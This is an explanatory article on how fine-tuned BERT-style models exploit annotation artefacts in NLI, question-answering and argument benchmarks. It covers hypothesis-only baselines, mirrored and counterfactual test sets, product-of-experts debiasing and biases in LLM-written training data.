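# Brittleness of fine-tuned BERT-style models: numbers, names and dataset bias in language-understanding benchmarks

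## Fine-tuned language models and the benchmarks that scored them

Researchers at Google released the language model BERT in October 2018. It is a transformer, a kind of neural network that turns each piece of a text into a list of numbers (a vector) and then adjusts each vector, layer by layer, according to the others. For about four years, people who wanted a program to judge whether one sentence follows from another, or to find the answer to a question in a passage, usually took BERT or a similar model and trained it further on thousands of examples of that task. By 2019 such models scored higher than paid human annotators on several standard tests.

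Many of the same models then failed on changes that would hardly trouble a person, such as a number larger than those in the training examples, a different first name, or a sentence that reused another sentence's words but did not follow from it. The explanation starts with how engineers trained these models and what the tests could measure.

### Pre-training and fine-tuning

BERT is an encoder, so it turns text into vectors and does not write text. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, gave it a vocabulary of 30,000 subword tokens, which keeps common words whole and splits rare ones into fragments. A word like "hummingbird" or a long number may take two or three tokens. Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020), in *A Primer in BERTology*, a survey of more than 150 studies of the model, point out that two numbers of similar value can be split into quite different fragments.

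Each token starts as a vector that encodes the token and its position. A series of layers then updates these vectors. In each layer, every token's vector takes in information from all the other tokens, to its left and right, with weights that the network computes anew for each text. The word "bank" therefore gets a different vector beside "river" than beside "loan". The smaller of the two main versions has 12 layers and 110 million parameters (the network's adjustable numbers), and the larger has 24 layers and 340 million parameters.

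The parameters get their values in two stages. During pre-training, the model processes ordinary text, in BERT's case about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, and predicts a random 15% of the tokens from the rest. This requires no human labeling. Most of the chosen tokens are replaced with a placeholder, but one in ten is replaced with a random token and one in ten is left unchanged, so that the model does not come to depend on the placeholder, which never appears in later use. Devlin and colleagues added a second task, in which the model judged whether one stretch of text had actually followed another or came from elsewhere.

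Fine-tuning is further training on the labelled examples of a single task. The engineer adds a small output layer on top of the encoder and trains all the parameters, old and new. For a task with three possible labels, the output layer adds 2,304 parameters to the smaller BERT, which uses 768-number vectors and has 110 million parameters already set by pre-training. Anyone starting from the pre-trained model could reproduce any result in the BERT paper in an hour or less on one of Google's specialised processors, which probably helps explain why the method spread so fast.

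A sentence pair makes the procedure concrete. The task is natural language inference (NLI): given a first sentence, the premise, decide whether it entails a second sentence, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open (the label for this is "neutral"). Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, give a pair whose premise is "I have never seen a hummingbird" and whose hypothesis is "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying". The program joins the two into one sequence, with a classification marker in front and a separator after each sentence, and tags every token with the sentence it belongs to. The sequence goes through all the layers, so tokens of the premise can influence tokens of the hypothesis from the first layer on. The output layer then uses a single vector, $C$, the one that has formed at the position of the classification marker. Multiplying $C$ by the new parameters $W$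 gives one score $s_k$ for each label, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$s = CW^{\top}, \qquad P(k) = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

If the scores are 2 for entailment, 1 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the model answers entailment. This is correct, since someone who has never seen a hummingbird has never seen one sitting still. If the two sentences are swapped, the correct label becomes neutral, although hardly a word has changed, because a person who has never seen a hummingbird at rest may have seen plenty in flight. In fine-tuning, each example adjusts all the parameters slightly so that the correct label would have received a little more probability. The procedure does not specify how the model should arrive at the label.

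For question answering, the output layer consists of two vectors, $S$ for the start of the answer and $E$ for its end. Joshi, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *SpanBERT*, use the question "Which NFL team won Super Bowl 50?" Suppose the passage contains the sentence "The Denver Broncos defeated the Carolina Panthers." Question and passage go through the encoder as one sequence, and every passage token $i$ comes out with a vector $T_i$. The score of the span from token $i$ to token $j$ is

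$$S \cdot T_i + E \cdot T_j, \qquad j \ge i$$

and the span with the highest score is the answer. If "Denver" has a start score of 6 and "Carolina" one of 4, while "Broncos" has an end score of 5 and "Panthers" one of 4, then "Denver Broncos" gets 11 and "Carolina Panthers" gets 8. (The long span from "Denver" to "Panthers" gets 10.) A model of this type can only copy words out of the passage, and in its basic form it always returns some span, whether or not the passage holds an answer.

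Many of the experiments also use two variants of BERT. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) presented the model of that name as a better-trained BERT. It keeps BERT's design but drops next-sentence prediction, hides different tokens each time a text is repeated in training, and was trained for longer on ten times as much text. SpanBERT, by Joshi and colleagues, learned to predict whole runs of hidden tokens instead of scattered ones, partly from the visible tokens on either side of each run. This training suits tasks whose answer is a span of text.

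### The tasks

Most of the evidence on NLI comes from SNLI and MultiNLI, two collections of sentence pairs labelled by crowdworkers paid per item online. SNLI has about 550,000 pairs. MultiNLI has 393,000 for training and takes its premises from ten kinds of source, among them fiction, government reports and transcribed speech. There are three labels, so random guessing gets about a third right. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) lists the MultiNLI accuracies of successive encoders: 86.7% for the larger BERT, 90.2% for RoBERTa, and 91.1% for the large version of DeBERTa, a later encoder from Microsoft.

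Paraphrase detection also takes two sentences, but the label is only yes or no, depending on whether they mean the same thing. "How can I learn to swim?" and "What is the best way to learn swimming?" match, while "How can I teach my son to swim?" matches neither. The largest collection, Quora Question Pairs (QQP), comes from a website where users post questions. Of its 364,000 training pairs, 63% are non-matches, so a program that always answers no would be right on most of them.

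In extractive question answering, the answer is a span of a given passage, as in the Super Bowl example. The standard test was SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, with about 100,000 questions that crowdworkers wrote on Wikipedia paragraphs. Researchers score it by exact match (EM), the share of answers identical to the reference answer, and by F1, which gives credit for partial overlap. If the reference is "Denver Broncos", the answer "Broncos" scores zero on exact match and two thirds on F1. A second version, SQuAD 2.0, adds questions that the passage does not answer. Devlin and colleagues handled these by letting the model select the classification marker to indicate that there was no answer.

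In multiple-choice commonsense questions, the task is to pick the most plausible option. One item in *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) has the statement "My body cast a shadow over the grass", and the model must choose whether the cause was that the sun was rising or that the grass was cut. The usual method pairs the statement with each option, runs each pair through the encoder separately, and picks the option with the highest score. An option that the model could recognise as correct from its wording alone would also get the highest score.

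### GLUE, SuperGLUE and the human baseline

GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, appeared in April 2018. It averages results on nine existing English datasets, including MultiNLI and QQP, into a single score. The organisers kept some of the test labels private and ran a public ranking. They wanted models that went beyond "the detection of superficial correspondences between inputs and outputs", and they chose a mix of large and small training sets to favour models that carried knowledge from one task to another. OpenAI's first GPT model scored 72.8, BERT reached 80.5 in the autumn of 2018, and by early July 2019 the record was 88.4, above the 87.1 that non-expert human annotators had scored.

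The same organisers had included a small diagnostic set with GLUE, written by hand to cover negation, quantifiers and similar phenomena; the hummingbird pair comes from it. Its score is a correlation, where 0 means uninformed guessing and 1 is perfect. In the SuperGLUE paper, Wang and colleagues report that models scored 0.42 on this set while people scored 0.80, and that models did no better than chance on some phenomena. So a system could beat the human average on GLUE and still do far worse than people on sentences a linguist had carefully chosen.

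They responded with SuperGLUE, a harder set of tasks released in May 2019. They collected about 30 proposed tasks, tested BERT and human annotators on those that met their formal criteria, and kept eight that were neither too hard for untrained people nor too easy for BERT. They wanted a "simple, hard-to-game measure of progress" towards general language understanding. People averaged 89.8 and BERT averaged 69.0. Models took about a year and a half to close the gap. According to *DeBERTa* (2020), a single DeBERTa model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 89.9 at the end of December 2020, and a combination of several such models reached 90.3 a week later.

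| Test | BERT | Later encoder | Human estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 80.5 | 88.5 (RoBERTa, 2019) | 87.1 |
| SuperGLUE | 69.0 | 90.3 (DeBERTa, 2021) | 89.8 |
| SQuAD 1.1, F1 | 93.2 | 94.6 (SpanBERT, 2019) | 91.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0, F1 | 83.1 | 88.7 (SpanBERT, 2019) | 89.4 |

These human figures deserve some suspicion. Most SuperGLUE baselines come from crowdworkers who had only a short practice phase, whereas the models had trained on the full training sets. The DeBERTa model that scored 89.9 has a higher average than people, but it beats them on only three of the eight tasks. It loses on the other five, including the shadow-on-the-grass task, where people scored 100 and DeBERTa 96.8. Much of its advantage comes from one reading test, MultiRC, on which the human annotators got every answer option right for only 51.9% of the questions. That figure may reflect careless annotators or disputable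 answer keys as much as difficulty. On the other seven tasks, people average 93.1 and DeBERTa 91.9.

*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) also cautioned, in its account of the record, that a higher average did not mean AI had passed people on every task. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) recomputed the ranking by expressing each result as a fraction of the human one, including the diagnostic sets, and using a geometric mean instead of the ordinary average. DeBERTa then scored 0.987, just below people, so whether a model in this range counts as "human-level" depends on how the results are averaged.

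By then GLUE had become a general marker of progress for the whole field, according to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), and people read its scores as evidence about language understanding in general, though the meaning of "understanding" is disputed. Storks, Gao and Chai had already written in *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019) that it was debatable how much real progress the near-human scores reflected, because researchers had found statistical biases in the datasets.

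### What an in-distribution test can distinguish

All the scores above come from in-distribution tests, which use held-out examples collected in the same way as the training examples. These tests detect when a model has merely memorised its training set, but they are much worse at detecting when it has learned the wrong rule.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show this with a toy problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around, because it had learned positions and ignored shapes.

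The general point fits in one line. Let $f$ be the intended rule and $g$ some other rule, and let $e$ be the fraction of the test distribution on which they give different answers. Then

$$|\,\mathrm{acc}(f) - \mathrm{acc}(g)\,| \;\le\; e = P\big(f(x) \ne g(x)\big)$$

On examples where the two rules agree, both are right or both are wrong, so these examples add the same amount to both accuracies. Any difference in accuracy comes from the fraction $e$ of examples on which the rules disagree.

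Suppose the intended rule and a rival rule disagree on 30 of the 1,000 test examples in a yes-or-no task, so that $e$ is 0.03. Both rules match the official label on 930 of the other 970 examples. On the 30, the intended rule matches the label 28 times and the rival rule twice, because two examples are mislabelled. The intended rule then scores 95.8% and the rival rule 93.2%. A researcher who sees 93.2% on a leaderboard cannot tell whether the model follows the rival rule or a slightly imperfect version of the intended one. If the rules disagreed on only 5 examples in 1,000, the gap could not exceed half a point, which is less than the sampling error of a score near 95% on a test of that size (about 0.7 points). On a test made up of only the 30 examples where the rules disagree, the intended rule scores 93% and the rival rule 7%. A challenge set applies this principle by using examples built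 so that a particular wrong rule gives the wrong answer.

A model may still learn the right rule when $e$ is small. With stars and moons, $e$ was zero in both training and testing, so nothing in the data could have taught the network to prefer shape. But MultiNLI is so large that 3% of its training pairs is nearly 12,000 examples on which the rival rule fails. A model might well learn from them, though this has to be tested by experiment.

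Varied test material does not guarantee protection against dataset bias. MultiNLI has a separate test section with premises from kinds of sources absent from the training set, and the larger BERT scored 85.9% there, compared with 86.7% on the other section. But the same crowdsourcing project produced the pairs in both sections, so both could reflect the same habits among its workers.

An artefact is a regularity in a dataset that predicts the label but is not part of the task; Geirhos and colleagues speak of "shortcut opportunities". A shortcut is a rule a model has learned that works on the benchmark but fails where the intended rule would succeed. For example, cows in photographs mostly stand on grass, which is an artefact. A classifier that answers "cow" when it detects grass has learned a shortcut, which a picture of a cow on a beach would reveal. Similarly, if premises and hypotheses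 that share most of their words are usually labelled "entailment", the dataset has an artefact, but only a test of a trained model can establish whether that model relies on word overlap. One can find an artefact by counting, without a model. The makers of GLUE found one in their own question-answering task, where an early release allowed a model to solve an easier problem than the one they had described, and they replaced the data.

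According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), almost all of today's large generative models are decoders, transformers that learn by predicting the next token. Users mostly direct these models with written instructions instead of adding a new output layer, so a weakness measured in a fine-tuned encoder should be tested again in them before anyone assumes they share it. Encoders remain the sensible choice when the output is a label, a span or a search score, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026). In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) found that fine-tuned BERT-family models did about as well as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four classification tests, and often better, at between a tenth and a hundredth of the cost and delay.

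## Correct answers from part of the input

One way to look for artefacts is to withhold something the task requires and count how many answers are still correct. In NLI, this can be the premise. Whether "Nobody is in a pool" follows depends on the premise, so a classifier that sees only the hypothesis should do little better than one that always gives the most common label, which scores 34% on SNLI. In 2018, two research groups trained hypothesis-only classifiers, and both got about two thirds of the SNLI test set right. BERT had also come within three points of untrained people on a set of short arguments, but a similar test in 2019 showed that it could get most of that score from part of the input.

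### Why the hypotheses give the label away

Each SNLI crowd worker saw a caption from the photo site Flickr and wrote three new sentences: one that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. MultiNLI's workers did the same with more varied premises. The workers knew the label before they wrote each sentence, so they could use the same approach every time they wrote for that label.

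Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, illustrate crowd workers' habits with the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." For entailment, the worker wrote "There are at least three people on a loading dock", which leaves out the people's sex and makes their number less exact. The neutral sentence adds a motive (she is selling the sticks to help provide for her family), and the contradiction adds "not" (she is not taking money for the sticks).

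To find such habits across the whole dataset, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information of each word $w$ and each label $c$:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

The value is zero if the word appears with the label exactly as often as chance predicts. With three equally common labels, it can reach $\log 3$ for a word that appears with only one label. They added 100 to every count so that a few chance occurrences could not put a rare word at the top of the list.

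Entailed hypotheses had general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", which workers probably put in place of "dog", "guitar" and "beach". Neutral ones had details that the premise neither confirms nor rules out, such as "tall", "sad" and "favorite", and clauses giving a cause or purpose. The markers of contradiction were "nobody", "no", "never", "sleeping" and "cat". A sleeping person cannot be doing what the caption describes, and "cat" was probably a marker because so many of the photographs show dogs.

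SNLI's instructions may have encouraged some of this. In their worked example, two dogs are running through a field. The entailed sentence is "There are animals outdoors", the neutral one has puppies running "to catch a stick", and the contradiction has the pets sitting on a couch.

A later count by Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, covers 133,629 SNLI hypotheses and gives, for each word, the share of its occurrences that fall under one label:

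| Word | Label | Share with that label | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | entailment | 95% | 128 |
| least | entailment | 92% | 78 |
| first | neutral | 87% | 298 |
| tall | neutral | 85% | 418 |
| Nobody | contradiction | 93% | 592 |
| sleeping | contradiction | 84% | 1,747 |

The word pair "nobody is" appears only in hypotheses labeled contradiction, according to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025). But words that signal a label are rare. Even "sleeping" occurs in little more than 1% of the hypotheses, so a classifier needs many such words to get two thirds of the answers right.

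The length of a hypothesis is also a clue to its label. In SNLI, neutral hypotheses have a median length of nine tokens, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer, perhaps because the quickest way to write something true is to delete words from the premise. Every word comes from the premise in 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, compared with 0.2% of the others.

### Scores without the premise

Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that counts words and word pairs and does not represent sentence structure. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used InferSent, a neural sentence encoder that predates BERT. In the table, "mismatched" is the MultiNLI section drawn from kinds of source that are not in the training data, and "matched" is the section drawn from kinds that are. The InferSent scores on both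 sections come from the development sets.

| Classifier | SNLI | MultiNLI matched | MultiNLI mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label | 34.3% | 35.4% | 35.2% |
| fastText, hypothesis only | 67.0% | 53.9% | 52.3% |
| InferSent, hypothesis only | 69.0% | 55.5% | 55.2% |

Stronger encoders find a little more. Proebsting and Poliak got 72% on SNLI with BERT.

Poliak and colleagues ran their hypothesis-only classifier on ten datasets, and on six it beat always guessing the most common label. The largest gains relative to that baseline's score were on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets for which workers had written hypotheses to fit a label. There was no gain on three of the five datasets where people had only judged ready-made pairs. Automatically generated hypotheses can also contain artefacts. A program had generated one of the ten datasets from linguistic annotations, with hypotheses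 such as "The judge was aware of the dismissing". The classifier scored 86.6% on it, six points above the best published result for a system that also had the premise.

Some of this success may be legitimate. One of the ten datasets contains the hypothesis "Humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes", and anyone who knows some biology can guess that a science text will support it. Poliak and colleagues accept that such background knowledge is part of understanding language, though an inference task is not meant to be solved with that knowledge alone. Background knowledge does not justify treating the word "cat" as evidence of contradiction.

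### The hard subset

Gururangan and colleagues then split each test set into an "easy" subset, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and a "hard" subset containing the rest. They trained three leading NLI models of the time, all older than BERT, on complete sentence pairs and tested them on both subsets. On SNLI, the best model scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy subset and 72.7% on the hard one. On matched MultiNLI, its corresponding scores were 77.0%, 87.6% and 64.1%. They concluded that the models relied heavily on artefacts and that the field had overestimated its progress.

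The drop is real, but even a flawless model would show some of it. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 SNLI pairs by hand and disagreed with 7.3% of the labels. If those labels are wrong, and a hypothesis-only classifier matches a wrong label one time in three, two thirds of the wrong labels would be in the hard subset and make up about 15% of its examples. A model that always gave the true answer would then score about 85% there. On this rough estimate, the best of the three models is 13 points below that score. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, measured 80.5% for BERT on the same subset, only about 5 points below the estimated 85%.

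Deleting the easy examples would not repair the dataset. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word mostly in entailed and neutral hypotheses, making it an artefact that points to those labels instead. Many easy examples are also good ones, because a model should learn that a dog is an animal. Gururangan and colleagues attribute the problem to the mixture of examples and would prefer to balance the markers across the labels. The designers of the argument task had unintentionally made such balancing easy.

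### Choosing the missing step of an argument

A warrant is the unstated assumption that connects an argument's reason to its claim. For example, "It is raining, so you should take an umbrella" assumes that it is bad to get wet. Each item in the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task has a reason, a claim and two candidate warrants, one that makes the reason support the claim and one that makes it support the opposite claim. In one item, the reason is that people can choose not to use Google, and the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly. The correct warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google. The alternative is that they all do, which would support the claim that Google is a harmful monopoly.

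Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, fine-tuned the larger BERT on this task 20 times from different random starting points. The best run reached 77.0%, compared with averages of 79.8% for people without training and 90.9% for people with training. The median of 71.2% describes BERT's performance better, because the training set has only 1,210 items and BERT failed to learn anything in 5 of the 20 runs. Niven and Kao were still surprised that any run came so close to untrained people, because choosing correctly in the Google item requires knowing what a search engine is and how redirection bears on a monopoly.

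As in other multiple-choice tasks, BERT scores each option separately, so any wording that is more common in correct warrants can raise a warrant's score, whatever the argument is about. Niven and Kao defined two measures of how useful such a cue is. Let $n$ be the number of items, and let $\alpha_k$ be the number in which the cue $k$ occurs in one warrant but not in the other. The cue's productivity $\pi_k$ and coverage $\xi_k$ are

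$$\pi_k = \frac{\text{items among the } \alpha_k \text{ where the warrant with } k \text{ is correct}}{\alpha_k}, \qquad \xi_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{n}$$

Coverage is how often the cue can be used, and productivity is how often it then points to the right answer. With two options, the cue is worth learning if its productivity is above 0.5.

The strongest single-word cue was "not". The rates for the training set correspond to about 800 items in which only one warrant contains "not", and in about 520 of them that warrant is correct:

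$$\xi_{\text{not}} \approx \frac{800}{1210} \approx 0.66, \qquad \pi_{\text{not}} \approx \frac{520}{800} = 0.65$$

A program that picked the warrant with "not" whenever it could, and guessed otherwise, would get $0.66 \times 0.65 + 0.34 \times 0.5$, or 60%, of the training items right. On the test items, the coverage is 0.77 but the productivity is only 0.52, so the same program would score about 51.5%. "Not" alone therefore explains almost none of BERT's test score. Niven and Kao found other cues, including "is", "do", "are", "will not" and "cannot". They also found that BERT depended less on "not" than two simpler models did on the items that were easiest for BERT. They take this to mean that BERT had learned subtler combinations of words.

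To measure the effect of all such cues together, they trained and tested BERT with parts of the argument missing.

| Input to BERT | Best run | Median run |
|---|---|---|
| Reason, claim and warrants | 77.0% | 71.2% |
| Warrants only | 71.2% | 67.5% |
| Reason and warrants | 75.0% | 57.4% |
| Claim and warrants | 73.2% | 50.3% |

The best run still scored 71% when it was given only the warrants, without the reason or claim that would make them part of an argument. Restoring the reason raised the score by four points, and restoring the claim raised it by two. Niven and Kao add these gains to the 71%, get 77%, and conclude that cues account for the entire result.

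That sum is unreliable because it uses the best of many unstable runs and because separate gains need not add up. In the median run, adding only the reason or only the claim to the warrants made BERT worse. The medians support the more modest conclusion that the wording of the warrants was enough for about four fifths of BERT's margin over chance. BERT scored 17.5 points above chance with the warrants alone and 21.2 points above chance with the whole argument.

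The mirrored test set is much better evidence. Since the alternative warrant leads to the opposite claim, negating the claim makes the alternative correct. For every item in the validation and test sets, Niven and Kao added a copy with the claim negated and the correct answer switched. In the copy of the Google item, the claim is that Google is a harmful monopoly, and the correct warrant is now that all other search engines redirect to Google. Most of the negated claims already existed elsewhere in the dataset, and a native speaker wrote the others.

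Every cue in the warrants now points to the wrong answer as often as to the right one. If the warrant with $k$ is correct in $\pi_k\alpha_k$ of the original items, it is correct in $(1-\pi_k)\alpha_k$ of the copies, and the new productivity is

$$\frac{\pi_k\alpha_k + (1-\pi_k)\alpha_k}{2\alpha_k} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The same holds for any combination of cues in the warrants and the reason. A model whose answer does not depend on the claim picks the same warrant in both versions of an item, so it gets exactly one version right.

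BERT, still trained only on original items, scored a median of 50.5% on the mirrored test set, with a best run of 53.3%. If it kept its 71% on the originals, it would have scored about 30% on the copies, so it would usually have chosen the same warrant after the claim was reversed.

Niven and Kao write that "BERT has learned nothing about argument comprehension". That is a fair description of these fine-tuned models. It applies less clearly to what BERT could have learned from other data, because training on the original items gave it little reason to use the claim. When they also trained BERT on negated items, it scored above chance, but they attributed this to word statistics that link claims with warrants.

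### What a partial-input score leaves open

If a hypothesis-only classifier scores 67%, the hypotheses contain information about the labels. An ordinary NLI model, which is trained separately and on both sentences, might use that information, or it might use the premise, which is a better guide. A low score does not show that a dataset is free of artefacts, because some artefacts involve both sentences. For example, a classifier that receives only the hypothesis cannot detect word overlap between the hypothesis and the premise.

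Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested a RoBERTa model trained on complete SNLI pairs. They chose test examples that a hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a simple word-counting model had got right, because these were likely to contain artefacts, and edited each premise so that a different label became correct. In one example, the original premise describes a girl walking an ox through a green field, and the hypothesis is "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." In the edited premise, she sits on the ox as it carries her through the Sahara, so the correct label changes from contradiction to entailment.

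Srikanth and Rudinger edited 300 SNLI pairs, 50 for each change from one label to another. RoBERTa labelled 73% of them correctly on average, while the word-counting model, given the same full input, scored 16%. So RoBERTa did use the premise, often when the hypothesis alone suggested a different label. But it had scored 91% on the ordinary test set. Srikanth and Rudinger also describe its accuracy on the edited pairs as consistently above 70%, although it was only 42% on pairs changed from neutral to entailment, where the hypotheses still had whatever wording marks a neutral sentence.

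On a larger scale, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, replaced each premise with one drawn at random from another example, so that it was unrelated to the hypothesis and the right label was almost always neutral. They counted how often a model changed its label after the swap, using only examples it had first labelled as entailment or contradiction. On RTE, a small and older entailment dataset, the rate was between 97% and 100% for every model that had learned the task. On MultiNLI it ranged from 47% to 82%, with the larger BERT at 64% and the larger RoBERTa at 70%. The larger BERT therefore gave the same answer for an unrelated premise in about a third of these cases.

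The two studies disagree less than their titles and summaries suggest. Srikanth and Rudinger used SNLI, which Elazar and colleagues had to leave out because its captions are so alike that a random premise about "a man" often seems to describe the same man as the hypothesis. When Elazar and colleagues checked 50 swapped pairs, the neutral label was right for only 35. Both studies found models that use the premise much of the time but sometimes fall back on the hypothesis. How often they fall back depends on the dataset, and the hypothesis-only score does not predict it well. In other tasks, such as finding answers in a passage, Elazar and colleagues found that models nearly always reacted to a swap even where partial-input scores were strong.

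They acknowledge that their test would not catch a model that simply answers "entailment" when the sentences share many words, because randomly paired sentences share few.

Elazar and colleagues also tested a 2022 version of GPT-3, prompting it instead of fine-tuning it. With no examples in the prompt, it changed its answer after 93% of the swaps on MultiNLI. With three examples of each label, this fell to 62%, even though its accuracy on the ordinary test rose.

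### Training against a known artefact

Training on swapped pairs can correct this problem in fine-tuned models. Elazar and colleagues added mismatched pairs, labelled neutral, to the MultiNLI training set of T5, a text-to-text model from Google. The rate at which T5 changed its answers rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, and its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%. However, the added pairs had exactly the same form as the test pairs, so the result does not show that T5 reasoned better from relevant premises.

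A different repair, the product of experts, leaves the data alone and puts the hypothesis-only classifier to work. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues published a version in September 2019, as did Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*. A small "bias-only" model learns to predict the label from the hypothesis. The main model receives both sentences, but during training the engineers multiply its probability $p_k$ for each label by the bias-only model's probability $b_k$ and compute the error from the result:

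$$\hat{p}_k = \frac{p_k\, b_k}{\sum_j p_j\, b_j}$$

Training on this error updates only the main model, which is used alone at test time. Each training example raises the main model's score for the correct label $y$ in proportion to $1 - \hat{p}_y$, rather than $1 - p_y$ as in ordinary training.

Suppose two training pairs have the same hypothesis, "Nobody is in the pool". In pair A, the premise is "A boy is swimming in the pool" and the label is contradiction. In pair B, the premise is "The pool is closed and empty" and the label is entailment. The bias-only model gives both pairs the same probabilities. Because of "nobody", it assigns 0.90 to contradiction and 0.05 to each of the other two labels. The main model has just begun training and assigns one third to every label, so the normalized product equals the bias-only probabilities.

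| Pair | Correct label | $b_y$ | Ordinary push | Push with the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | contradiction | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| B | entailment | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.95 |

Pair A loses 85% of its influence because the word "nobody" already gives away its label. Pair B now counts nine and a half times as much as pair A. Pair B also keeps its influence for longer, because the product favours contradiction until the main model rates entailment 18 times as likely as contradiction. Only the premise can justify that rating. When a hypothesis contains no clue, the bias-only model gives each label a probability of one third, and training proceeds as usual.

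Clark and colleagues tested the method on an artefact they had planted. They put a token in front of each MultiNLI hypothesis that matched the label 80% of the time in training and was random in the test. An ordinary model (a recurrent network, not BERT) scored 69.4% on that test, and the product of experts raised this to 76.3%. A model trained with random tokens, and so with no artefact to learn, scored 78.9%, which means the method recovered most of the accuracy lost to the artefact. On a test where the token still matched the label as often as in training, the method lowered accuracy from 86.5% to 81.3%, as expected when a model stops using a helpful clue.

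On real artefacts the gains for BERT are small. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Test set | Ordinary BERT | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI, full | 90.5% | 90.1% |
| SNLI, hard subset | 80.5% | 82.2% |
| MultiNLI mismatched, full | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| MultiNLI mismatched, hard subset | 75.8% | 76.8% |

InferSent, the weaker model, gained nearly 5 points on the SNLI hard subset and lost 4 on the full test set. BERT's largest gain came in fact verification, which means deciding whether evidence from Wikipedia supports a claim. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) notes that classifiers that see only the claim do well there too. The method raised BERT from 56.5% to 66.3% on a test set in which every claim appears with each label, much like the mirrored arguments.

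The approach requires someone to know the artefact in advance, and removing one shortcut can leave another in place. On HANS, a challenge set for word overlap, the BERT trained not to rely on clues in the hypothesis scored slightly lower than the ordinary one (60.4% against 61.9%). Clark and colleagues add that the main model learns little from the examples that the bias-only model gets right, which effectively shrinks the training set.

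Multiplying the two sets of probabilities also assumes that, given the label, the artefact is independent of everything else in the example. Clark and colleagues deliberately broke this assumption by adding a second token that showed when the first was unreliable. The main model then learned to cancel out the bias-only model, which gave it a bias in the opposite direction. Where the first token was unreliable, it assigned a probability of 22.5% to the label that token indicated, instead of the 33% that an unbiased model would assign. The researchers largely prevented this by letting the main model learn how much weight to give the bias-only model for each example.

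Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, trained ELECTRA-small, an encoder with 14 million parameters, on SNLI. Debiasing changed accuracy from 89.3% to 89.1% and lowered agreement with a hypothesis-only model from 49.9% to 45.0%. This is weak support for the method. The formula gives each example a smaller weight the more confident the hypothesis-only model is, right or wrong, and does not multiply probabilities as the title implies. The paper puts the hypothesis-only model's accuracy at 57.7% in one place and 45.8% in another, both far below what fastText achieved in 2018. It reports no test on the hard subset. On 150 examples with negation and word overlap, the debiased model scored 82.7% and the baseline 78.9%, a difference of about six examples.

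### Artefacts in data written by language models

Engineers often ask language models to write training examples because this is cheaper and faster than paying crowd workers. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave three 2023 models, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, SNLI's original instructions and a third of its training premises, and had them write hypotheses. They then trained a BERT classifier on the hypotheses alone. It scored 96% on GPT-4's data, 91% on Llama's and 86% on Mistral's, compared with 72% on hypotheses written by people.

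The labels were mostly sound. In a manual check, Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels, slightly more than for SNLI. They dropped a fourth model, Google's PaLM 2, because they agreed with only 77% of its labels. But the generated hypotheses were repetitive. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appears more than 10,000 times in GPT-4's training hypotheses, and roughly one in three of its contradictions mentions swimming. For example, GPT-4 contradicted "Two women are hiking in the wilderness" with two women swimming in a pool. Mistral's equivalent phrase was "sitting on a bench". A classifier that used only ten well-chosen words scored over 60% on each of the three machine-written sets, but on SNLI it barely beat always guessing the most common label.

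The models shared many of the crowd workers' habits. GPT-4 and Llama wrote "person" and "activity" in entailed sentences, and all three models added intentions or relationships to neutral ones. A BERT classifier trained on the human hypotheses was right on 88% of GPT-4's, compared with 72% on SNLI, so GPT-4 seems to have followed the crowd workers' habits more consistently than they did. Some of the marker words, including "There", "Someone" and "couch", came from the example in the instructions.

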